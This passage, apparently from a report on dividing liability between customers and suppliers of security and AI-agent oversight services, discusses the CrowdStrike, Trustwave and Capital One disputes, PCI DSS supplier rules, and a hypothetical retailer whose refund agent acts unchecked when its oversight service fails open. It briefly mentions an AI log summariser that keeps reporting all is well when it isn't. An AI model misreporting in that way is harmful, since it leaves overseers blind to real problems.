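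In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed the gross negligence claim to proceed. She cited Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update "on one computer before its deployment". She also cited a public statement by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". The trespass claim also survived. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta argues that CrowdStrike installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent.

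KSL reports that a narrowed fraud claim survived the ruling, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* lists fraud among the claims the judge threw out. Either way, she was deciding only whether Delta could try to prove its allegations, and Georgia's test at that stage is lenient.

The cap matters more than the number of claims that survive. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told The Register that he expected the claims to be capped in the single-digit millions if they had any merit. That would be less than 2% of Delta's net loss, an even smaller share than the retailer's. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive, had warned in Security Management in October 2024 that such caps can leave a customer with only "a nominal victory". According to CrowdStrike, the two sides were still exchanging evidence in March 2026.

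While Delta pursued its supplier, CrowdStrike, the US government investigated the airline over the disruption and closed the case in June 2026 (iTnews, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*). Delta was accountable to the government whether or not CrowdStrike is liable to Delta.

*Clorox v. Cognizant* concerns a service in which people, not software, were supposed to check callers' identities. Clorox, a maker of household goods, had outsourced its computer help desk to Cognizant. In a lawsuit filed in California in July 2025, it alleged that in August 2023 help-desk staff gave new passwords to a caller posing as an employee without checking the caller's identity. Clorox put its losses from the resulting cyberattack at about $380 million and accused Cognizant of breach of contract and gross negligence, among other things. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow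 set of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

An approval vendor could make the same defence, that it agreed to carry messages and not to protect the company's money. Whether that defence worked would depend largely on what the contract and its documents required. If they stated that no refund may go ahead without a named approver, the vendor could hardly argue that checking for a name was somebody else's job. If they described the service only as "human oversight", the vendor's duties would be much more open to dispute.

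### Are the caps fair?

Vendors have good reason to limit what they pay. The retailer's fee is $60,000, but the vendor doesn't decide how many refunds the agent can issue or how large they can be. Another customer's agent might handle payments a hundred times larger. A vendor with 200 customers like the retailer would have revenue of $12 million a year. If an update caused the same loss at 20 of them, full compensation would come to $25.2 million, more than twice that revenue. The vendor would probably go bankrupt, and its remaining customers would lose their oversight.

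Customers can answer that the exclusions already deal with the settings that vendors don't choose. HiddenLayer's terms put mistyped thresholds and unlinked connections on the customer before the cap ever applies. The claims that remain, like the one over the faulty update, are mostly about the vendor's own work, and the cap then cuts those down as well. Honigman objects that the customer ends up absorbing the loss although it has the least control over the underlying technology. That is a fair description of a faulty update, though not of a mistyped threshold. (Whether caps also make vendors less careful is a separate question, for the economics of liability.)

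Vendors can also insure against some of these losses, as CrowdStrike does for Falcon Complete. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike offered settlements to some customers, in amounts it called immaterial, and its insurance covers them entirely. It still recorded about $178 million of expenses related to the incident over the two financial years to January 2026, after subtracting what it expected from insurers. A cap on customers' claims does not limit a vendor's legal bills or what it spends to win back trust.

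Customers can buy insurance too, but Honigman warns that insurers are limiting their cover for AI. A customer may also end up in a dispute with its insurer. United Airlines' cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owed nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

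A higher liability cap for selected risks is probably the most practical compromise. *Contracting around AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that customers can sometimes pay more for an enterprise plan with a higher cap. *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, would keep ordinary defects under the general cap, with repair as the first remedy, and set separate or higher caps for specific risks such as breaches of confidentiality. It would also divide the risk by who controlled the step that failed, so the vendor would be liable for a flaw in the code it delivered, and the customer for modifying that code without checking it again.

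An oversight contract could treat updates that weaken a control as one of those specific risks. If it capped the vendor's liability for such updates at ten times the annual fee, the retailer could recover up to $600,000, nearly half its loss. The vendor would know the most it could owe each customer and could insure against that amount or charge for it. The retailer would still recover nothing if it caused the loss itself by typing $5,000 instead of $500.

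## What do payment-card security rules demand of customers and suppliers?

The retailer and its vendor can divide a loss in almost any way they agree on, but they have less freedom over card security, because retailers that take cards must follow the card industry's rules. These rules have long covered outside suppliers, including firms that only monitor a customer's systems. They are fairly precise about who must do what and who must prove it, but much less precise about who pays.

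### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, sets out how companies must protect card numbers and related data. The Council is an industry body founded by the big card companies. The standard has twelve groups of requirements, on matters such as network security, access to data and logging. Version 4.0.1 dates from June 2024.

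The Council leaves enforcement to the card brands, such as Visa and Mastercard, and to *acquirers*, the banks that handle card payments for shops. These organisations also decide which suppliers must undergo an assessment, as the Council explains in *How is an entity's PCI DSS compliance impacted by using third-party service providers?*

Card networks enforce their security rules through a chain of contracts. After hackers stole debit-card numbers and PINs from a company called DAS, Visa and Mastercard charged First Bank more than $1 million, according to Cybercrime Review, a legal blog. A bank can pass such charges on to a merchant. The restaurant chain P.F. Chang's became liable after a card breach because it had agreed to indemnify its acquiring bank. It failed to recover the money from its insurer because a court held that the policy excluded liability the company had taken on by contract,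 according to Inside Privacy's *P.F. Chang's Ruling Highlights Potential Pitfalls of Cyber Insurance*.

### What each side must do

Requirement 12.8 covers a customer's dealings with its suppliers. WithPCI's *12.8 Risk to information assets associated with third-party service provider (TPSP) relationships*, a page on a site that reproduces the standard, lists the main duties. The customer must:

- keep a list of every supplier that receives card data or could affect its security;
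- have a written agreement with each one;
- investigate suppliers before hiring them;
- check their PCI DSS status at least once every 12 months;
- record which requirements each supplier meets and which the customer meets itself.

Under Requirement 12.8, suppliers do not have to comply with PCI DSS. According to the Council's guide to the supplier rules, *Third-Party Security Assurance* (2016), a customer can hire a supplier that has never been assessed, but must then include the supplier's relevant systems in its own assessment. Some card brands are stricter and allow only approved suppliers for certain services.

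Hiring a compliant supplier doesn't make the customer compliant either. The customer remains responsible for its own compliance, according to a note to the first of these duties, reproduced in WithPCI's *12.8.1 A list of all third-party service providers (TPSPs)*. The retailer can therefore outsource a task, but its bank will still hold the retailer responsible for meeting the requirement.

Requirement 12.9 places matching duties on suppliers. Under 12.9.1, a supplier must acknowledge in a written agreement that it is responsible for the security of the card data it holds for the customer. The acknowledgement must also cover customer data that the supplier doesn't hold, to the extent that its service could affect that data's security. According to the notes in WithPCI's *12.9.1 Additional requirement for service providers only*, a statement on the supplier's website is not enough, and neither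 is a certificate or a table of duties unless it is part of the agreement. Under 12.9.2, the supplier must give customers information about its compliance and about which requirements each side is responsible for.

The acknowledgement is a stronger commitment than anything in the oversight contracts described earlier, but its required wording doesn't mention money. A supplier could accept responsibility for security and still cap its liability at 12 months' fees in the same document.

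### Suppliers that never touch a card number

PCI DSS applies to any supplier whose service could affect the security of card data, even if the supplier doesn't handle the data itself. Examples in the Council's 2016 guide include firms that manage firewalls, monitor audit logs or maintain air conditioning, if their work gives them access to the protected systems or helps to defend them.

PCI DSS covers a vendor if its service could affect the security of card data, even if the vendor never sees that data. For example, a company that watches for intruders doesn't need to see its customers' card numbers, but those numbers are less safe if it stops watching. This rule matters for agent oversight because a vendor could otherwise argue that it isn't accountable because it only carries messages.

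A requirement also counts as not in place for the customer if a supplier meets it on the customer's behalf but provides no evidence. The Council gives the example of a firm that manages a customer's network security. If the firm can't or won't show that it meets the requirement, the customer fails that part of its own assessment, even if the firm's work is excellent.

The customer is thus penalised when its supplier fails to provide evidence. This is harsh, but it gives the customer a strong reason to agree before signing what evidence it will receive. It also helps suppliers with good records win business from those without them. The rule is harder on a small shop with little bargaining power that buys from a large supplier. If the supplier refuses to share information, the Council's guide suggests asking it to put the refusal in writing, which would document the problem but not solve it.

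### The responsibility matrix

Companies often record who meets each requirement in a *responsibility matrix*, a table that names the customer, the supplier or both. PCI DSS requires the information but not this format. The Council recommends the matrix as one option in its guidance on how suppliers can show that they comply, *What evidence is a TPSP expected to provide to customers*.

The rows below are an invented example, for a retailer whose oversight vendor records each time an AI agent opens a customer's payment record.

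| PCI DSS requirement | Who meets it | Retailer's part | Vendor's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: Limit access to what each job needs | Both | Decide what the agent may open | Limit its own staff's access to the retailer's systems |
| 10: Log and monitor activity | Both | Connect every system that holds card data | Record each access and protect the record |
| 10.4: Review the logs | Vendor | Act on the vendor's reports | Review entries and report anything unusual |
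| 12.8: Manage suppliers | Retailer | Check the vendor's status every year | Provide evidence when asked |
| 12.10: Respond to incidents | Both | Run the response and tell the bank | Alert the retailer and give investigators the logs |

The last two columns are the most useful part of the matrix. If it listed only "both" for logging, the parties could still argue over an unconnected payment system, since the retailer might say the vendor should have noticed it. The columns make clear that connecting systems is the retailer's job. A careful retailer would also ask the vendor for a monthly list of connected systems, which it could compare with its own.

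### What an attestation proves

An *attestation of compliance* is a signed statement of the result of a PCI DSS assessment. It is evidence that someone assessed particular services against particular requirements by a certain date. The assessor may be independent, but some suppliers can assess themselves using the Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Service Providers and Attestation of Compliance* (2025).

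In its guide, the Council tells customers to check whether a vendor's attestation names the service they are buying, and whether the assessor tested each requirement fully, partly or not at all. A vendor might have an attestation for hosting data but none for the logging service it sells to the retailer. A firm on the card brands' lists of compliant suppliers may also be listed for a different service.

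An attestation also cannot show that the supplier's controls still work six months later, or that nobody has already broken in. Visa's list of compliant suppliers has carried a warning that an assessment is only a snapshot. Oversight vendors' software may change every week, so a yearly assessment would reveal little about an update like the one that approved the retailer's unanswered requests.

### A vendor that keeps the access logs

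If the retailer relies on its oversight vendor's log to show who opened customers' payment records, the vendor is in scope for PCI DSS, even if each entry contains just the agent's name, the time and an order number, with no card details. The Council's *What is the scope of a PCI DSS assessment for service providers* sets out three considerations for deciding which requirements apply to such a supplier.

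First, if the vendor's software can reach the retailer's card systems or holds passwords to them, the vendor must show that it limits this access to what the service needs. The LiteLLM break-in shows why this matters even for a supplier that never looks at card numbers.

The second is whether the vendor meets a requirement on the retailer's behalf. It does here, because the retailer relies on the vendor's log, so the logging requirements apply to that service. The third is whether the vendor's service helps to store, process or transmit card data. If refund instructions containing card details pass through the vendor's checkpoint, the vendor must also secure the checkpoint.

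If the vendor can't show at the retailer's next assessment that it keeps the logs properly, the retailer fails the logging requirement. The retailer could reduce that risk by keeping its own log and using the vendor's as a second copy. The vendor might still be in scope because of its access, but the retailer would no longer depend on it to prove that logs are kept properly.

None of this would help much with the $1.26 million of wrongful refunds. PCI DSS protects card data, and an agent can refund 1,400 customers too much without exposing any card numbers. The rules on suppliers are a useful model for agent oversight, but they don't cover most of what the retailer bought.

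### A person has to answer for the AI

In September 2025 the PCI Security Standards Council published principles for using AI in payment systems. The principles are guidance only, but AI systems must still meet any PCI requirement that already applies. The Council reasons that AI systems are not people and "cannot accept or take on responsibility", so they should not give management-level approvals or do other jobs that require formally accepting responsibility.

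The Council also wants companies to log what an AI system does, including its inputs and reasoning where possible, and to hold a person responsible for its actions. Even if a large team runs the system, ultimate responsibility should "come down to a single individual".

AI may still supply information for a human's approval decision and carry out the action afterwards. In the Council's example of installing software updates, the approval may range from blanket permission to a separate decision for each system, depending on the risk. AI may also take protective steps on its own during an attack, such as isolating part of a network.

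Under these principles, the vendor's AI could summarise the $900 oven refund for the manager, but it shouldn't make the decision if that requires a manager's authority. The Council also warns that AI that summarises logs might keep reporting that all is well when it isn't. A retailer that relied on such summaries would need somebody to check them against the original entries now and then.

The principles don't specify whether the responsible person should work for the customer or the supplier. For refunds it would naturally be one of the retailer's managers, because the vendor has no authority to give away the retailer's money. That manager would have to explain the bad weekend even if the vendor's update had caused it, and could hardly do so without access to the vendor's records. Naming one person as responsible doesn't establish who was at fault.

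### Heartland's insurers and the $30 million

Trustwave, a security company that assessed businesses against PCI DSS and investigated card breaches, faced several lawsuits over its work. These lawsuits are a reasonable guide to what happens when a customer, or its insurer, tries to recover a loss from the security firm it hired.

The largest case involved Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for merchants. Trustwave scanned Heartland's systems for weaknesses and certified it as compliant in 2007 and 2008. Hackers entered Heartland's business network through a payroll program in December 2007. Heartland noticed within two days but failed to remove all the malicious software, which had reached the payment network by May 2008. The breach exposed about 130 million card accounts, according to Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach*, although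 a court later put the number stolen at more than 88 million.

Trustwave had certified Heartland as compliant with PCI DSS, but after the breach Visa found that Heartland had violated the standard. Visa rejected Heartland's argument that Trustwave's 2008 report proved its compliance. Visa calculated that Heartland owed $138 million, and the two companies settled for $60 million.

Two of Heartland's insurers, Lexington and Beazley, paid it $20 million and $10 million. An insurer that has covered a loss can take over the customer's claims, and in 2018 the two insurers used this right to demand the money from Trustwave. They alleged that Trustwave's tests had missed the malicious software. Trustwave replied that its assessment was no guarantee against a breach and that it had never managed Heartland's security.

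In 2019 a Delaware court dismissed the insurers' claims for breach of contract, negligent misrepresentation and gross negligence, among others, because they came too late. Only the claims under Trustwave's promises to indemnify Heartland survived. In March 2024 the judge declined to decide those without a trial, leaving several disputes open:

- **Which contract applied.** Heartland had signed three contracts with Trustwave or a firm that merged into it. The insurers relied on one that contained an indemnity, while Trustwave said it had done the 2007 scans under one that did not.
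- **Who chose what to scan.** The scans left out the payroll program. The insurers' expert blamed Trustwave, but the card industry's scanning procedures gave the final responsibility for that choice to the customer.
- **What Heartland had disclosed.** Heartland apparently told Trustwave that it had found a weakness, without fully explaining that somebody had already used it. The two sides disagreed over whether the contract required Heartland to report more.
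- **Whether the cap applied.** The 2007 contract limited Trustwave's liability to the fees Heartland had paid, which the insurers estimated at $80,000. It also contained an indemnity with no stated limit, and the judge found the two clauses contradictory.

The judge held that the cap was enforceable if it applied. The insurers would then get about a quarter of 1% of their $30 million. Like vendors, the judge reasoned that a security company is not its customers' insurer and that one mistake could bankrupt it.

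Trustwave did lose one argument, that Heartland's poor response to the first intrusion had broken the causal link between Trustwave's work and the loss. The judge was unconvinced because Heartland needed approval from Trustwave or a similar firm to stay in business, and so would probably have followed Trustwave's advice. An oversight vendor with the power to stop a customer's agent might find it equally hard to argue that the customer would have ignored a warning.

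Trustwave had also discarded its working papers for the 2008 report by the time the insurers made their demand, though it had kept them while others were suing Heartland. The judge refused to hold this against Trustwave because the earlier litigation had ended almost three years before. A customer that wants to use a supplier's records in a dispute needs a contract that says how long the supplier must keep them.

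### Euronet and Affinity Gaming

In December 2011, Euronet, another card processor, discovered a breach of about two million card numbers. One of its software suppliers had failed to turn on encryption. Euronet paid about $6 million in damages. Its insurer, National Union, sued Trustwave in 2014, alleging that faulty security services had caused the breach.

In May 2016 a Delaware judge permanently dismissed the claims that Trustwave had given an implied warranty of accuracy, according to JD Supra (2016). The judge found no legal basis for such a warranty, and the contracts had validly disclaimed implied warranties anyway. The judge also dismissed twelve claims against an affiliated company, Trustwave Holdings, but let National Union refile them once it found out "which Trustwave entity performed what task". A good responsibility matrix would have recorded that before the breach. The 2016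 ruling did not decide whether Trustwave had to pay, and the case was still producing court papers in December 2017, according to Justia's *National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, Pa. v. Trustwave LTD* (2017).

Affinity Gaming, a casino operator, hired Trustwave in October 2013 to investigate a card breach, which is a different job from a PCI DSS assessment. Trustwave finished in January 2014 and, according to Affinity, said it had contained the breach. That April, another firm's test found signs that malicious software was still running. According to Affinity's complaint, as described in SecurityWeek's *Trustwave Sued by Casino Operator Over Breach Investigation*, a further investigation concluded that the intruders had been active before and after Trustwave's assurance. Trustwave disputed the allegations.

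Affinity did better than the insurers at this early stage. Trader (2016), in *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row*, reports that a Nevada federal judge let the claims for breach of contract and fraud proceed. The judge dismissed the claims for gross negligence, negligent misrepresentation and breach of an implied duty, but allowed Affinity to amend them. The fraud claims rested on what Trustwave had allegedly said about its abilities. Law360's case page, *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc* (2015), lists no later ruling. If the companies settled, the terms might never become public.

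Outsiders have had less success. Two banks sued Trustwave and Target after the retailer's 2013 breach, then dropped the case within days of each other. Trustwave said Target had never outsourced its data security to the company, according to eWeek's *Banks Drop Lawsuit Against Target, Trustwave*.

### Do the rules move losses?

PCI DSS helps move losses from the banks to the companies that suffer breaches. Visa used it against Heartland, and indemnities like the one P.F. Chang's signed can pass such charges on to a merchant. The rules do much less to move losses from a customer to its supplier. In the Trustwave cases, the customers' and insurers' chances of success depended on the contracts, the deadlines for suing and what Trustwave had said about its work. In the dispute between Heartland's insurers and Trustwave, the relevant PCI documents partly helped Trustwave, because the scanning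 procedures made the customer responsible for choosing what to scan.

However, three lawsuits against one company are limited evidence. All three breaches happened before suppliers' written acknowledgements became mandatory in 2015, so the cases don't show how a court would treat such an acknowledgement. Trustwave was also mainly testing or investigating other companies' controls. An oversight vendor that runs the control itself would find it harder to argue that someone else was responsible for security.

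Insurers are still suing suppliers in other fields. In February 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court revived insurers' claims against Blackbaud, a software company that hosts data for charities and schools, over a 2020 ransomware attack. *Delaware Supreme Court revives insurer claims in Blackbaud ransomware case* (Romero, 2026) reports that the claims involve payouts to 97 policyholders. The lower court had dismissed them partly because the insurers described their customers' losses as a group (*Delaware High Court Rescues Cyber Insurers’ Subrogation Claims*, Insurance Journal, 2026). An insurer with records of what each customer bought and what the supplier promised would be in a stronger position, and PCI DSS already makes companies keep those records.

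The paperwork can also prevent losses, because a retailer that asks for evidence every year may discover that nobody is reviewing its logs and fix this before a theft. But if it wants the vendor to pay when the log review fails, it also has to put that in the contract, with a liability cap high enough to cover a meaningful share of the loss.

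## What did disputes over cloud breaches settle about shared responsibility?

The card industry wrote the rules that divide responsibility for security between shops and their suppliers, but cloud providers, which rent out computers and storage over the internet, set the division in their own contracts. A 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank, tested that division. The bank agreed to pay $270 million in penalties and compensation, and Amazon, its cloud provider, paid none of it. But the main US case ended before the judge decided whether Amazon owed the victims a duty of care, and a Canadian case against both companies continues.

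### Where Amazon draws the line

In AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon accepts responsibility for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, machines, networks and basic software that run its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers its own data and settings and anything it builds there. For example, Amazon has to keep strangers out of the data centre, while the customer has to decide who may open a file stored there.

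Amazon and its customers divide responsibility for security differently depending on the service. A customer that rents a virtual server through EC2 must install security updates for the operating system, maintain any software it adds and configure the firewall. With S3, Amazon's file storage service, Amazon maintains the operating system, but the customer still chooses how to encrypt its files and who can read them.

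Amazon describes some tasks as shared, but Amazon and the customer do them separately. Each trains its own employees, and Amazon configures its own equipment while the customer configures its own databases and applications. This division doesn't clearly cover a product's default settings. Amazon chooses them, but they take effect in the part of the system that the customer is supposed to secure. Much of the argument over the Capital One breach was about a default setting.

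### What happened at Capital One

Capital One was moving to the cloud. It had eight data centres of its own in 2014 and planned to have none by the end of 2020 (Hackett, 2019, *After the Capital One Breach, Should Big Business Fear the Public Cloud?*). In March 2019, a former Amazon employee copied data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada, most of whom had applied for the bank's credit cards. The bank learned of the theft from an e-mail on 17 July, almost four months later.

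Stark, a consultant who once ran the US securities regulator's internet enforcement office, collected the early explanations. He quotes the security news site KrebsOnSecurity, which attributed the breach to two of the bank's settings. The bank had misconfigured a firewall, so an outsider could use it to pass requests to an internal Amazon service that issues temporary credentials. The bank had also given the firewall far more access than it needed, so the credentials opened a large store of customer files.

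Encryption apparently didn't protect the files. According to a later lawsuit summarised in *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach*, Amazon's system decrypted them for anyone with the right credentials.

Both companies blamed the configuration. Capital One said the weakness was in its own infrastructure and was "not specific to the cloud", and Amazon repeated the phrase. Amazon added that its service "was not compromised in any way and functioned as designed". Stark was suspicious that Amazon had cleared itself so quickly and without mentioning any independent investigation. He also described how closely the two companies had promoted each other, which is a reason not to give their agreement too much weight. Capital One was also about to close its last data centre, so it had little to gain from telling the public that its cloud provider was unsafe.

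### The argument about Amazon's design

Amazon's statement that the service had worked as designed did not answer critics who objected to the design. Evan Johnson, a security manager at Cloudflare, told Hackett that Amazon's technical set-up had made the breach "much worse". In a blog post that Stark quotes, Johnson wrote that this type of weakness was common, well known and hard for customers to prevent, and that Amazon's platform had no built-in protection against it. According to Stark, other experts had discussed the weakness since at least 2014, and people had repeatedly asked Amazon to improve its defences.

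Both sides can cite Amazon's standard customer agreement. It makes customers responsible for "properly configuring and using" the services, which covers both of the bank's mistakes. It also commits Amazon to "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their data, which Stark thinks could arguably require safer defaults. He leans towards Amazon on the contract as a whole. However, Capital One's contract is not public, and a customer of its size may well have negotiated different terms.

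In November 2019, Amazon introduced a stricter version of the service that issues credentials, with added protection against this kind of attack. The older version remained available, and existing customers had to switch to the new one to get the full protection. The change shows that a safer design was possible, but it doesn't prove that Amazon had been negligent. US courts generally do not accept a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, partly because doing so would discourage companies from making improvements.

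### The bank pays twice

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb called it the first significant penalty on a bank over a data breach (*OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach*, 2020).

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that Capital One's failures began around 2015, well before the theft. The bank didn't properly assess the risks before moving its systems to the cloud, and then didn't set up adequate network security, data loss protection or alert handling. Its internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and when they did raise concerns, the board didn't do enough to hold managers to account. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings.

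The OCC was deciding whether Capital One had managed its own risks, and its order does not mention Amazon. It would have been a poor defence for the bank to say that its supplier's product was hard to use safely. The order therefore establishes a good deal about Capital One's failings but almost nothing about whether Amazon was also at fault. The OCC (2020) also gave the bank credit for how it notified customers and repaired the problem. The fine went to the US Treasury, not to the people whose data the intruder had copied.

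Those people sued both companies in more than 60 lawsuits, which ended up before one federal judge in Virginia. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval* (Webster, Siegel, Riebel and colleagues, 2022), by the plaintiffs' lawyers, sets out the terms of the settlement. Capital One pays all of a $190 million fund for about 98 million Americans and must improve its security practices for at least two years. Amazon is not a party to the agreement, but the plaintiffs give up their claims against it too.

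The fund comes to about $1.94 per person before legal costs, although most people were unlikely to claim. Those who did could recover up to $25,000 of documented losses, plus payment for time spent dealing with the breach. The judge approved the settlement in September 2022.

Capital One and Amazon both denied liability, according to American Banker's *Capital One settles class action cyber lawsuit for $190 million*. The settlement doesn't establish how the two companies should divide the cost. To recover part of it from Amazon, Capital One would have to rely mainly on their private contract.

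### What the US court decided about Amazon

In April 2020, both companies asked the judge to throw out the whole case. That September, he refused to dismiss most of the claims. Mealey's (2020), a legal news service, reported that claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and breach of contract went ahead at least in part. The judge had decided only that the plaintiffs could try to prove their case, although Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) opened by stating that Amazon "can't avoid liability".

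Amazon's strongest defence was that it owed Capital One's customers nothing, since its contract was with the bank. Both companies also challenged the judge's view that Virginia's negligence law protects personal information. Capital One argued that the state's courts had applied that law only to physical injuries, not to purely economic losses, and Amazon joined its request that he reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court's Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020). The judge stood by his ruling and later asked Virginia's highest court to decide the question, but it declined.

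In July 2021, Amazon asked for judgment without a trial, again arguing that it owed the plaintiffs no duty of care. They replied that Amazon should have secured its networks and known about the threats to Capital One's data, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021). The judge heard the arguments that September. The parties settled before he ruled, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022), so the case did not decide who was at fault. A lawyer for another cloud provider could still point out that Amazon paid nothing into the settlement fund, while a lawyer for breach victims could point out that Amazon failed to get the claims against it thrown out early.

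Other US courts have since let a cloud supplier's customers' own customers sue it. In October 2024, a federal court in California held that consumers had plausibly alleged that Accellion, a seller of file-transfer software, owed them a duty of care, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024). WBK's *Consumers' Negligence Claims Survive in Data Breach Class Action Against Cloud Provider* describes a similar ruling in South Carolina. Like the Virginia ruling, both came early in the litigation. The Accellion plaintiffs also had a simpler complaint because they alleged weaknesses in the supplier's own product, whereas Amazon could point to settings that its customer had chosen.

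### Canada may provide an answer

About six million of the people affected were Canadians, and Canadian courts have disagreed about whether they can sue. An Ontario judge dismissed a proposed class action against Capital One and Amazon as "doomed to fail", and the province's appeal court agreed. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Del Giudice v. Thompson*, the judge objected to both the legal basis and the drafting of the plaintiffs' claim, which had grown to $240 billion.

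In Quebec, a class action against both companies is going ahead. An appeal court widened it in February 2025, so the class can seek compensation for more than the cost of monitoring their card accounts. Both companies tried to appeal, but the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the appeals on 19 March 2026 (*Michael Royer, et al. v. Capital One Bank (Canada Branch)*).

At trial, both companies must answer claims that they broke privacy statutes and owe compensation, but only Capital One faces questions about breach of contract, the right to privacy and punitive damages. A judgment could find the bank and its provider each at fault under the same statute for different conduct, a finding the US settlement avoided. But that judgment would be made under Quebec and Canadian law, and the parties could settle this case too.

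### Snowflake's missing login step and Microsoft's paid logs

Two later breaches raise the same questions, though neither involved a misconfigured firewall. In 2024, thieves took data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data in the cloud. Many of the accounts they entered had no second login step, such as a code from the user's phone, so a stolen password was enough to get in. Snowflake offered that step but did not require it.

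Under the cloud providers' usual division of responsibility, the customers were at fault, because deciding how employees log in is part of security "in" the cloud. Each customer could have turned on the second login step at any time, but only for its own accounts. Snowflake ran the login system, so it could have known which accounts lacked the step and made it compulsory for all of them.

The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's e-mail service was a different kind of failure because the intruders got into a system that the provider ran. Detailed records of who had opened which messages revealed the intrusion, but customers had to pay extra for those records at the time. A customer on a cheaper plan might have been unable to discover that intruders were reading its mail.

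Providers can fairly charge for some records, because storing billions of entries costs money and many customers never look at them. Charging for the evidence a customer needs to detect the provider's failures is much harder to defend. The provider then earns more from customers who want to check its work, and customers who don't pay are less able to complain.

### How good is the providers' defence?

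Providers have good reasons for leaving settings to their customers. A folder that anyone can read would be a disaster for a bank's credit applications but is sensible for the pictures on a public website. Amazon's computers hold both folders and their settings, but only the customer knows what the files are for and who should see them, and therefore whether a setting is wrong. Most customers would object if Amazon read their files to find out.

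The trade press broadly agreed with the providers in 2019. AWSInsider (2019) blamed exposures like Capital One's mainly on users' mistakes, not flaws in the platforms. Ed Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, told Hackett that most businesses were still safer in the cloud than running their own systems. He thought people should compare the cloud with those systems, not with perfection. That is a good argument against leaving the cloud, but a cloud service can be safer than a company's own data centre and still have a bad default.

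The defence is weakest for settings that are wrong for nearly everyone. Hardly any company wants its firewall to pass a stranger's request to the service that issues credentials, and a provider can see that without knowing the customer's business. A provider can also learn from problems across many customers, which a single bank can't. By August 2019, the FBI had alleged that the Capital One intruder had targeted more than 30 other organisations. If a provider keeps hearing of the same mistake, it has reason to ask whether its product makes that mistake likely.

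The plaintiffs tried to use this kind of knowledge against Amazon. A later complaint, *Edmondson et al v. Capital One Financial Corporation et al*, alleged that all the defendants knew of the particular weakness and did nothing effective about it. That was always likely to be hard for outsiders to prove. In the main case, the plaintiffs' lawyers reviewed over 350,000 documents from the two companies, nearly three million pages in all, and deposed company witnesses 46 times. They also had to fight over thousands of documents that Capital One wanted to withhold under a privilege protecting banks' dealings with their supervisors. Lawyers will do that much work on behalf of 98 million people, but a retailer with a claim capped at $60,000 could not pay for it.

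### An oversight service that fails open

Suppose the retailer's oversight service fails open by default, as Copilot Studio and Oathpost do, and the retailer never changes that setting. One Saturday the service is down for six hours, and the agent issues 100 refunds above $500 without asking a manager. The refunds average $900, so the retailer pays out $90,000 unchecked, some of it to people who were owed nothing.

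Under the usual cloud division, the vendor would be responsible for the outage and the retailer for the setting. Terms like HiddenLayer's, which leave the rules to the customer, would probably divide responsibility in much the same way. The vendor could point to the manual page explaining how to fail closed. The retailer could reply that it had never decided to let refunds through unchecked, and that the vendor had made that decision when it designed the product.

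The vendor would be right that it can't choose the best setting for everyone. If a shop's refunds stop for an afternoon, some shoppers will be annoyed. If a hospital's agent can't order blood during an outage, stopping may be more dangerous than carrying on without a check. The vendor doesn't know how much harm it would do to stop or to carry on unchecked, but the customer usually does.

But the vendor could require each customer to choose between failing open and failing closed before the software handles any payments. There would then be no default to argue about, and a dated record would show who made the choice. A retailer that chose failing open after a plain warning would have little cause to complain about the setting, although it could still complain about the outage. A vendor that insists on a default should be able to explain why that default suits the actions its customers' agents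 usually take. Failing open is hard to justify in a product sold to control payments.

The vendor also knows more about how often this goes wrong, because it can count how many of its 200 customers have left the default in place and how often its service has failed to reply. Each retailer knows only its own setting and may never have noticed an outage. If 150 of those customers had never changed the setting, the vendor would have good reason to suspect that many didn't know it existed, and it could easily e-mail them a warning. The Capital One litigation leaves it unclear whether a US court would hold the vendor liable for failing to do so, so a careful customer would write a duty to warn into the contract.

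Evidence is a particular problem in an outage because the service that has stopped may be the one that normally keeps the record, and the vendor cannot log requests that never reach it. The retailer's bank records would show 100 refunds but not why nobody had approved them. The software running the agent could log each time it waited for an answer and went ahead without one, and the vendor could report when its service was down. With both records, the retailer could find the unchecked refunds on Saturday evening and start asking for the money back. If the vendor included its outage times only in a more expensive plan, a retailer on the basic plan might not discover the problem until the monthly accounts.

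## How do bank regulators divide responsibility for outsourced work?

The retailer gets a right to be warned about a dangerous setting only if it negotiates for one. A bank in the European Union has more help, because the law dictates much of its contract with a technology supplier. Bank regulators are also firmer about accountability than the card industry or the cloud providers. A bank that pays another company to do a job stays fully responsible to its regulator for the result. Regulators are much less specific about which of the two companies should bear a loss.

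### Why the bank stays responsible

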